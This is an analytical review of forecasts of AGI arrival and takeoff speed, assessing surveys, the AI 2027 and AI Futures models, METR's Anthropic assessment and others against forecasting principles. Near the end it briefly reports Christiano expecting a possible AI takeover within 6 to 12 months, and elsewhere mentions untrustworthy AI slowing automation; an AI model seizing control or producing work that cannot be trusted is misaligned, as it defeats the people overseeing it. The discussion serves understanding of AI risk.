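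The 45% figure is less relevant. It comes from an experiment on eight conflicts, in which people acted out the parties' roles and the researcher used their decisions as forecasts. Role-playing might help predict how governments would react to AGI, but it's hard to see how it would help predict when AGI will be invented.

Unaided judgment also enters the careful forecasts, sometimes at the most important point. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an example. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the company's models were gaining on a set of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR then put AI's share of the current acceleration at roughly 80%, a figure it introduced with the words "We guess". The calculation is short:

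speedup from AI = 1 + AI's share × (total speedup − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This is close to the 1.7 behind Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts. If METR had guessed 50%, the result would have been 1.45.

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% is out of date. But forecasts that use employees' estimates of coding uplift could still be wrong because employees misjudge the effect.

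### Two questions, 69 years apart

In a 1940 survey, 96% of Americans said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 39% said yes when asked whether this extended to letting radicals hold meetings. Armstrong and colleagues use this example to argue that forecasters should ask a question in several ways and combine the answers.

Katja Grace and colleagues varied the form of their questions when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a stated number of years, which tends to produce later dates. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human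 workers.

Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the average forecast reached 50% only in 2116. They told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts to economic deployment, which doesn't fit that instruction. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. Full automation of occupations should therefore become feasible at about the same time as machines reach that level, or earlier.

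Grace and colleagues said they didn't know what caused the gap. One possibility is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may lead people to give later dates than thinking about "every task".

Answers to the two questions differ much less about the near future. Respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2037. For a planner worried about early arrival, the gap is therefore ten years instead of 69.

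A headline such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" therefore depends on which question the journalist picked. Combining the wordings, as advised, doesn't produce a solid date either, because the result depends on how they are averaged. The midpoint of the two years, 2047 and 2116, is about 2082, while the geometric mean of the waiting times (24 and 93 years from 2023) gives about 2070. These researchers had no stable median, or at least none that a single question could reveal.

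Sarma and colleagues knew of no newer survey of this size in early 2026, but a newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly questions AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other forecasting questions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. According to Lee, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That is easier in most respects than the earlier survey's milestone of doing every task more cheaply than people, yet LEAP's median date is three years later. Differences in definition can't explain the later date, so the choice of respondents or the form of the question probably matters a lot.

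LEAP also has wording problems. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes a question that asked panelists to divide their probability among scenarios of slow and rapid progress. It also cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which different wording changed people's estimate of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000. That survey asked about tiny probabilities, which people find especially hard to judge, so there is no reason to expect an effect that large on AGI dates.

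### Reasons against the forecast

The evidence on giving reasons comes mainly from two experiments with general knowledge questions. In the first, 73 people answered some questions normally and, for others, listed every reason they could think of for and against their answer. Listing reasons reduced errors in their confidence by 11%. In the second, giving one reason against the answer reduced errors by 4%, while giving reasons in its favor made little difference. So a forecaster gets little credit under this guideline for a long report full of supporting arguments.

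There can be reasons to think a forecast arrival date is too early and reasons to think it is too late. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues mostly considered why their model's dates might be too early. Lifland mentioned shortages of training data, and Brendan Halstead thought untrustworthy AI might hold back coding automation. Kokotajlo knew of no other argument strong enough to move him far from the model. Halstead also gave some reasons for an earlier date, such as higher spending on data centers. In November, METR's assessment showed faster progress than any of them had expected. Before publishing, forecasters could write two short explanations, one for an arrival five years earlier than forecast and one for an arrival five years later.

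LEAP collects written reasons from its panelists, which can reveal disagreements that their numerical forecasts don't show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attributed high company valuations and data center construction to a bubble, while others expected better AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically. People who agree on a number for such different reasons will probably react differently to new information.

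### Who makes the forecasts?

Promoters of large projects often overestimate demand. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study of 62 rail projects in which the median forecast of first-year passengers was 96% too high. Leaders of AI companies have a similar interest in telling investors that their product will soon be worth far more. The Economist, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims had "at least one eye on marketing".

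A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can still be right. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Company leaders also see unreleased models, which outsiders don't. Skeptics have reputations to protect too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, had published the book *AI Snake Oil* before they predicted slow change.

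A less obvious bias comes from who chooses to forecast AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of the participants in a forecasting survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas Grace's survey gave 2047 for the same definition. Three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They answered later than Grace's respondents, so newer evidence may account for some of the 17-year gap. But people who think AI will arrive soon and might kill everyone also have an obvious reason to take up AI forecasting, and people who expect little to happen before 2080 usually work on something else.

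Lifland once corrected for this. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes a history of Lifland's median dates for AGI, with the reasons as Lifland remembered them in January 2026:

| When | Median | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Close to Karnofsky's estimate; assumed that people in AI safety were biased toward early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | AI did much better than expected on two benchmarks |
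| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten, but probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the *AI 2027* timelines model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The model's later results, adjusted by hand |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down |
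| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |

Few forecasters publish anything this candid. The 2024 entries show how a forecaster's earlier correction for bias can gradually give way to the influence of the people around them. The move may still have been right, since those people may have had better arguments. But without notes from the time, even Lifland can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from social influence. A forecaster could avoid this problem by writing down the reason for each revision on the day they make it.

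Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, and they also worry about the data forecasters use. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The Llama 4 model that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed considerably from the version people could download. A forecaster independent of both companies could still have extended a trend through those scores.

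Forecasters who are fully independent of AI companies have difficulty getting good information, because the companies hold the best data on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, which it could do only because Anthropic gave it access.

### What can outsiders check?

Armstrong and colleagues ask forecasters to disclose their data and methods, and to explain how they chose them. In the supporting study of election polls, pollsters who reported more of the weaknesses in their methods tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.51. That doesn't prove that openness improves accuracy, because careful pollsters may be both more open and more accurate.

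The stronger argument for disclosure is that it lets other people find mistakes. One researcher found errors in a standard forecasting formula in 23 books and articles, most of which had been peer reviewed.

AI forecasters vary widely in how much they disclose. Cotra and Davidson published long reports with working versions of their models. The AI Futures Project lets visitors to its website change its model's parameters and see how the forecast dates change. Grace and colleagues published their survey questions. A leader who says only "two to three years" discloses a forecast without the method behind it.

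The AI Futures Project went further and advertised payments for criticism of the *AI 2027* forecast. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that it paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each. Lifland had also checked titotal's critique for factual errors before publication, despite disagreeing with much of it. Fixing the problems titotal and Johnson found, along with a few smaller ones, moved one method's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

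The project itself decided which criticisms deserved money, and it still rejects most of titotal's, but anyone can read both sides and run the code. Even with public code, readers can miss the faults. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another outsider describes running the same simulation and turning off superexponential growth because it looked suspicious, without noticing how strangely the curve behaved.

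Too much published detail can also confuse people. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, but they compared his new median with 2027, which had been his *most likely* year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so part of the reported delay wasn't real. Some reporters also attributed the date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's settings. The project called the articles' errors substantial, but acknowledged that it hadn't displayed the comparable figures prominently.

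The newest forecasts are partly a step back in disclosure, because they depend on METR's redacted report on Anthropic. For instance, METR concluded that growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's faster progress. Ifeng (凤凰网) notes that the public version leaves out the specific evidence for this. Anthropic may have good commercial or security reasons for keeping the evidence private, but readers can't check a conclusion that affects how much of the speedup to credit to AI.

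In an unusual disclosure, Sarma and colleagues say that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their review, with human researchers directing and checking the work. This is in slight tension with their advice on independence, but readers know about it only because the team disclosed it.

### Adjusting a model by hand

The AI Futures Project publishes its model's output alongside the forecasters' "all-things-considered" dates, which allow for what they think the model gets wrong. In April 2025, the method Lifland trusted most gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland published a later forecast of 2030 because the model might have a poor framework or leave something out, and because other approaches gave later dates.

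In January 2026 Lifland moved the new model's forecast date for the Automated Coder 1.5 years later. He moved its date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI 1.5 years earlier, because the model left out how AI would speed up hardware research and automate the wider economy. Together these changes shortened the model's gap between the two milestones by three years.

Forecasters can also adjust a model through its inputs, where readers are less likely to notice. Kokotajlo did this in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update when he cut the required time horizon from three years to one. At his four-month doubling time, a threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months, from the forecast.

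The 64% error reduction behind the guideline against such adjustments comes from a single experiment, in which 48 people reviewed statistical sales forecasts for the next period. Those without instructions changed 85% of the forecasts and had a typical error of 10%. Those who had to pick a reason from a list changed only 35% and had a typical error of 3.6%. The 64% reduction is therefore the difference between two ways of adjusting forecasts. Both groups would have had slightly lower errors if they had left the statistical forecasts unchanged.

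Other studies are less discouraging. In one, experts' adjustments made drug sales forecasts worse in 57% of cases but did no harm in the other 43%. A review found that adjustments helped in six of eight studies where the people making them knew the subject, but in only one of seven where they didn't. Armstrong and colleagues accept adjustments by experts who know about something important that the model omits. The experts should estimate its effect without seeing the model's forecast, follow a set procedure and write down their reasons.

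Lifland met some of these conditions. Lifland's reasons are public, and the model's omission of AI's effect on hardware research is important. But Lifland knew the model's dates, and published no procedure for turning "the model might be confused" into a number of months. Halstead came closer to a procedure in August 2026. To allow for unforeseen delays, he gave each simulation run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum between an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Someone who thinks six months is too long can change the number and rerun the model.

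In August 2026 Lifland wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate than the unadjusted model's December 2028, and was glad to have made the adjustment. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A superhuman coder should arrive before that, so if they're right, the unadjusted model was closer. Both judgments compare one forecast with another, because a superhuman coder hasn't arrived yet.

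Lifland was right to distrust the model, though, and to that extent his adjustment was a good one. Readers found serious faults in the model, and after the first round of corrections in May 2025, the same method gave a date of March 2030.

Even a confirmed success would be weak evidence about hand adjustment in general. Suppose you think it equally likely that Lifland's adjustments help 43% of the time or 75% of the time. One success would raise the probability of the 75% figure only from 50% to 64%. The guideline doesn't settle the question either, because its error figure comes from one experiment on short-term sales. It makes sense to keep publishing both dates and to score adjusted and unadjusted forecasts separately on quantities that resolve within a year, such as coding uplift or revenue. A few dozen of those results would provide far more evidence about Lifland's adjustments than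 a single date for superhuman coders.

### Ratings for judgment and disclosure

The judgment rating covers structured estimates, varied wording, reasons against the forecast, independence from the result and the handling of adjustments. The evidence for most of these practices is thin, so a poor judgment rating should count for less than a poor rating for failing to combine forecasts. The disclosure rating measures how much of a forecast an outsider can check.

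| Forecast | Judgment | Disclosure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biological Anchors* | Partly followed | Followed | Cotra chose the weights by personal judgment, but published the calculations |
| Full Takeoff Model | Partly followed | Followed | Davidson guessed many inputs, but let readers change them |
| *AI 2027* and its timelines forecast | Partly followed | Partly followed | The forecasters published their code and paid critics, but the write-up didn't always match the code |
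| AI Futures Model, up to August 2026 | Partly followed | Followed | The forecasters explained their adjustments, but mostly had no set procedure for making them |
| November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues | Partly followed | Partly followed | They showed their calculations, but relied on METR's guess and on private evidence |
| Survey of AI researchers | Followed | Followed | Grace and colleagues varied the wording and reported the conflicting results |
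| Metaculus and Manifold | Partly followed | Partly followed | Both reward accuracy, but participants don't have to give reasons |
| Dates from company leaders | Broken | Broken | The leaders have a commercial interest and published no method |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | Partly followed | Partly followed | Narayanan and Kapoor say what would weaken their thesis, but give no probabilities to check |

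## Can the speed of takeoff be forecast by any tested method?

No method of forecasting the speed of takeoff has a track record, because nobody has yet observed AI taking over AI research and measured how fast progress was afterwards. Forecasters have an argument about feedback, a few models based on it and, since 2026, some measurements from inside AI companies.

### The feedback condition

Once AI can do the work of the researchers who improve AI software, better software gives a company more or better researchers, who then improve the software faster. But each improvement also uses up an easy idea, leaving harder ones. Progress speeds up only if the gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

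With computing power held fixed, Kwa's equation for how fast software efficiency (S) improves takes this simpler form:

S′ = L^a × S^(1−b)

L is research labor, a (Kwa's α) sets how much extra labor helps, and b (Kwa's β) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, L depends on hiring. When AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L then grows in proportion to S, and we can put S in its place:

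S′ = S^a × S^(1−b) = S^(1+a−b)

Dividing by S gives a growth rate of S^(a−b). If a is greater than b, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If a is smaller, the software keeps improving but its growth rate falls. Each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before.

The table works this out for a first doubling of six months:

| a | b | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
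|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.9 months | 2 years 4 months |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.4 months | 15 years |

In the first row, the formula reaches infinity after 32 months. Real software would run into physical limits before then.

A takeoff that is slowing down can still be fast if it starts fast enough. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, even the last row would give a 1,000-fold improvement in two and a half years.

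### How well has anyone measured a and b?

Not well. Researchers usually estimate the ratio r = a ÷ b, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. The published values fall on both sides of that line:

- About 4: the central case in Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement on takeoff to *AI 2027*.
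- 2: Davidson's best guess in 2022.
- 1.2: the median in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI and where Davidson now works. Its range runs from 0.4 to 3.6.
- About 0.8: an Epoch AI estimate for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of its improvement.
- About 0.3: the middle of the ranges that Kwa used in his eight-parameter model for METR, which he calls educated guesses.

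These numbers measure slightly different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland count gains in the quality of AI researchers as well as their number, while Kwa leaves out any separate gain from better research judgment. But the definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Forethought spreads its probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which implies about a 58% chance that r is above 1 and progress would accelerate at the start.

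More historical data might not settle the matter. AI companies added researchers and chips at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much progress each caused. If chips caused most of it, the true value of a is lower than it looks, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would speed up progress less than expected.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model divides AI research on software and hardware into many tasks. It measures takeoff from the point where AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could do all of them. The main input is how much more effective compute the second point requires than the first. Davidson's best guess was about 10,000 times as much.

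Companies cross this gap by buying more chips, designing better ones and improving their algorithms. As AI gradually takes over more of the design and research, they cross it faster. Without AI's help, they would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.6 years if effective compute grew 13-fold a year, the starting rate in Kwa's model. Davidson's median for the whole takeoff was about three years, with roughly a 25% chance of less than one year and an 80% chance of less than ten.

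In Epoch AI's GATE model, too, AI earns revenue by automating work, and investors use the revenue to buy more chips. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI presents their model as a good guide to the period after AI has automated all of AI research, which the *AI 2027* forecast covers.

### The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that training compute would then stop growing. They divided the rest of the way to superintelligence into three stages. For each one, they estimated how long human researchers would take without AI's help, then how much AI would speed them up:

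| Stage | People alone | Speedup, start to end | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher.

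A short formula comes close to the results of their simulation. If the speedup rises by the same percentage with each unit of progress, from s₁ to s₂, then:

time with AI = (years for people alone ÷ s₁) × (1 − s₁ ÷ s₂) ÷ ln(s₂ ÷ s₁)

This gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years, so 118 years of human research would take about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median for the whole takeoff was about a year, with an 80% interval from three months to more than 70 years.

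The interval is that wide because the inputs are mostly guesses. For the last stage, the 80% interval for unaided human research runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The 19 years in the middle stage come from assuming that people would need ten years of research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best. Raising the five to ten increases the 19 years to 60 and lengthens the stage from under four months to about 11. FutureSearch's forecasters estimated that this stage would take a year. They estimated 0.55 years for the first stage, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure.

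The speedup of 25 has a revealing history. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated it in three ways:

1. Listing the ways that superhuman AI researchers would help, such as choosing better experiments and stopping bad ones early, and multiplying the separate speedups. This gave 417.
2. Starting with a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast, then adding extra copies, raising everyone to the level of the best and allowing for their lack of variety. This gave 26.
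3. Adjusting the answers of five current or former employees of AI companies, who had estimated the effect of having 30 fast AI copies of each colleague. This gave 24.

They rejected 417 because it felt too high, and were surprised that the other two methods agreed. But both methods use the same 2.5 multiplier for making every researcher as good as the best, which comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An error in that multiplier would push both answers in the same direction.

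They had also multiplied separate speedups to arrive at 5 for the superhuman coder. They acknowledged that extending this method to the next stage gave implausible results, but they still used 5. The five employees had the same problem when they estimated individual speedups, which multiplied to about 14, although their direct answers averaged about 5. Decomposition has a good record on quantities such as the volume of mail, but here it nearly tripled the employees' direct answer.

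### The AI Futures Model after the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model, which replaced this forecast in December 2025, separates coding from research taste. Coding alone can't drive a takeoff for long. Lifland told AXRP that in the model, even unlimited coding labor speeds up research only about 15-fold, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep speeding up research when more coding labor no longer does.

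Similarly, if research taste doubles m times whenever software efficiency doubles, progress can accelerate through taste alone when m is greater than b. To estimate m, Lifland's team first estimates how much more the best researchers at an AI company get out of an experiment than the median researcher does. They then estimate how quickly AI will move through that human range, based on how quickly it did so at other skills.

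With Lifland's December 2025 settings, the median case failed the condition because, if only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's speedup of research would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38% of the runs, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* forecast. The model also includes growth in computing power, which makes takeoff faster than it would be from taste alone.

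In the model's results, AI had a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance of doing so within three years. Lifland adjusted these to 30% and 60%. He later told AXRP that the median was two years, with about a 20% chance of more than ten.

Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's doesn't give the median time between them. When Lifland's median was 2032 for an Automated Coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, the median time between the two was only about 1.25 years. The first milestone's arrival date and the time between milestones both have long tails, so adding the two pushes the later median further back.

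In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its model, which now forecasts a somewhat slower takeoff. The model had assumed that AI benefits from a better algorithm as soon as someone finds it, but a real company first has to train a new AI with the algorithm. Simulating those training runs made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland made a smaller change in the opposite direction, using unpublished tests by P-Zero Research to raise the estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Halstead made very long takeoffs less likely by capping the time between an Automated Coder and top-expert AI at two, five or ten years in many of the simulations, since AI would eventually speed up chip production as well.

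By November, Lifland and colleagues were also citing a toy model of Davidson's. It gives superintelligence in about a year if software progress can accelerate without extra chips, but the different values of r don't settle whether it can.

Forethought's simulation varies three things: the speedup when AI first automates AI research (from 2 to 32 times), how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and r. Forethought estimated that software could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten, but said this involved a fair amount of guesswork. At the recent pace of roughly tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

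| Forecast | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | 3 years | 25% under 1 year, 80% under 10 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 1 year | 3 months to over 70 years |
| Lifland, with the AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 2 years | 30% under 1 year, about 80% under 10 |
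| Forethought | AI automates AI research | No fixed endpoint | None given | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under 1 |

These medians agree less than they appear to, because each forecast uses different start and end points for takeoff. Davidson worked on two of the four forecasts and Lifland on the other two.

### Could something hold takeoff back?

Limited computing power is the hardest objection to answer. A company with millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on a fixed number of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect of this limit from small, informal polls. Six AI safety researchers said that with a tenth of the computing power they would work at about 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on large experiments. They estimated that a staff working 30 times as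 fast on the same chips would make progress only seven times as fast.

The usual reply is that abundant labor helps a company waste less computing power. AI can check an experiment for bugs before it starts, run a smaller version, watch the results and stop it early. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that limited computing power would slow progress, but argues that such workarounds could still allow an explosion.

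Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labor can replace computing power, using data from four AI companies. In one version of their 2025 analysis, labor could replace it easily, but in a second version, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading models, labor could hardly replace it at all. The second version seems closer to what these companies do, but data from so few companies can't establish which is right.

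Training time is a more manageable problem. If every new model takes three months to train, a company can go through only four generations a year, however quickly its AI generates ideas. But the company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates how much this slows progress. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well raises that to six. If the pace would otherwise double after a single doubling of efficiency, the company needs two. Retraining therefore affects the most extreme forecasts most, as did the AI Futures Project's August change.

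The third worry is that some tasks will be hard to automate. Under Kwa's speedup rule, leaving even 5% of the research to people would limit the speedup of labor to a factor of 20. That 5% might include judging whether a surprising result is real, or whether an AI's work can be trusted. The AI Futures Project replies that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and that companies can change how they work to avoid tasks it does badly. Both replies are reasonable in the long run, but a takeoff forecast is about months, and a few tasks that are hard to automate could easily add a year.

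Much of the case for fast takeoff therefore depends on research taste, because taste could offset a shortage of chips. Lifland told AXRP that hardly anyone had publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves. In P-Zero's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks where a computer could verify the answer. METR's difficulties with AI-designed evaluations suggest that AI's taste is weaker on tasks without that kind of check.

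### What the early measurements can show

In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected to see little evidence about takeoff speed in the next year. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out 11 months later and changed many forecasts, but it is more relevant to when takeoff will start than to what happens afterward.

At present, AI speeds up progress by taking over a growing share of the research, which can make progress accelerate even if a is less than b. For instance, raising the automated share from 26% to 90% would make the remaining human labor go 7.4 times as far under Kwa's rule. With a at 0.2, software would then improve about 1.5 times as fast. Once AI does all the research, its share can't grow, and the outcome depends on a and b. A forecaster who extends today's acceleration beyond that point is assuming that the values of a and b will sustain it.

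Even the present speedup is uncertain. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025, and says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

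Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That would be important, but a company could cross the threshold and then stay near twice its old pace for years.

Anthropic has also estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this on ratings by its own models. Claude can lead work without doing it alone, so 26% isn't quite the automated share in Kwa's rule. If it were, labor would be only 1.35 times as fast, far below the factor of 4 to 9 that Cotra thinks a doubling of overall progress requires. Either Claude also helps a great deal with work it doesn't lead, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

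*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete the research tasks they are given without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so if they assign harder ones as their trust in the agents grows, the rise in the success rate understates the agents' improvement.

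Studies of coding uplift measure something narrower still. Even if their estimates agreed, they would cover only the part of research that the chip shortage limits first.

It would help if forecasters said in advance which results would change their minds. These are some possibilities:

| Measurement | Would favor fast takeoff | Would favor slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of Anthropic's research | The share nears 100%, and progress keeps speeding up | The share levels off, or rises while the pace stays near double |
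| OpenAI's task success | Agents succeed at week-long tasks and at choosing experiments | The weakest kinds of work stay weak |
| Coding uplift | New models improve faster as uplift rises | Uplift passes 10, but models improve no faster |
| Speedup of overall progress from AI | About 3.5 by May 2027 | Still below 2 in May 2027 |
| Progress after full automation, with chips held fixed | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Each doubling takes more time |

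The 3.5 comes from extending two values that Lifland and colleagues used in November. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, the part above 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. Another six months of growth at that rate would bring the total speedup to about 3.5. With a range as wide as METR's 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup, a single new reading might not be enough to distinguish between the two outcomes. Only the last row of the table tests the feedback condition directly, and no one can fill it in until takeoff is under way.

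Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" is among the best-known arguments for a slow takeoff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. His change of mind is notable because he was known for the earlier position, but Mowshowitz presents it as a reaction to METR's report, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

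### Which principles still help?

Without a backtest, which Kwa thinks is hardly feasible, nobody can say whether Davidson's model or the AI Futures Model forecasts takeoff better. An auditor can still check how each forecaster handled the uncertainty.

Decomposition helps when it separates things that behave differently. For example, splitting coding from taste shows which one can keep speeding up research when chips are scarce. Decomposition helps much less when forecasters multiply a list of guessed speedups, as the 417 shows. Asking for the total directly as well, and publishing both answers, is a simple safeguard.

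Ranges are more useful than medians here. Even an 80% interval as wide as three months to over 70 years shows that a government can't count on having a year to react. Sensitivity tests show which guess matters most. Changing r from 0.8 to 1.2 turns a takeoff that slows down into one that speeds up, so better measurements of r, or of how quickly AI's taste improves, would help more than another elaborate simulation.

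Forecasters should also say how takeoff speed depends on the starting date. In the AI Futures Model, early takeoffs tend to be fast, because the same settings speed up progress both before and after the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if automation comes late, companies will have far more chips by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 therefore can't assume it will arrive gradually.

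### Ratings for takeoff

These ratings measure whether the forecaster divided takeoff into sensible parts, gave a range and showed which inputs matter most. They can't measure accuracy.

| Forecast | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Biological Anchors* | Cannot be applied | Cotra forecast when transformative AI would be affordable, without a takeoff length |
| Full Takeoff Model | Followed | Davidson modeled the tasks and inputs separately, gave a range and let readers change the settings |
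| *AI 2027* and its takeoff forecast | Partly followed | Kokotajlo and Lifland gave very wide ranges, but kept a method for one stage that they rejected for the next |
| AI Futures Model, up to August 2026 | Followed | The forecasters separated coding from taste and reported how often progress accelerates |
| November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues | Partly followed | They compared several methods, but their full model kept fewer than 4% of its runs |
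| Survey of AI researchers | Cannot be applied | The questions behind the 2047 and 2116 dates ask about arrival, not speed |
| Metaculus and Manifold | Cannot be applied | The combined forecast is an arrival date |
| Dates from company leaders | Partly followed | Legg put full AGI three to six years after "minimal AGI", but showed no parts or sensitivity tests |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | Cannot be applied | Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a takeoff will happen, but give no probability or length |

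## Which AI forecasts have come closest so far?

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI or takeoff yet, but forecasters have also made smaller predictions about AI's test scores, AI companies' revenue and mathematical discoveries by AI. Enough of these can now be checked to compare the forecasters' accuracy.

### Two predictions from 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks bold public claims about AI, counts this forecast as a miss.

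A survey from the same year did better. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at Angry Birds. In 2023, Scott Alexander wrote in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* that the researchers seemed to have got the pace of progress "just right".

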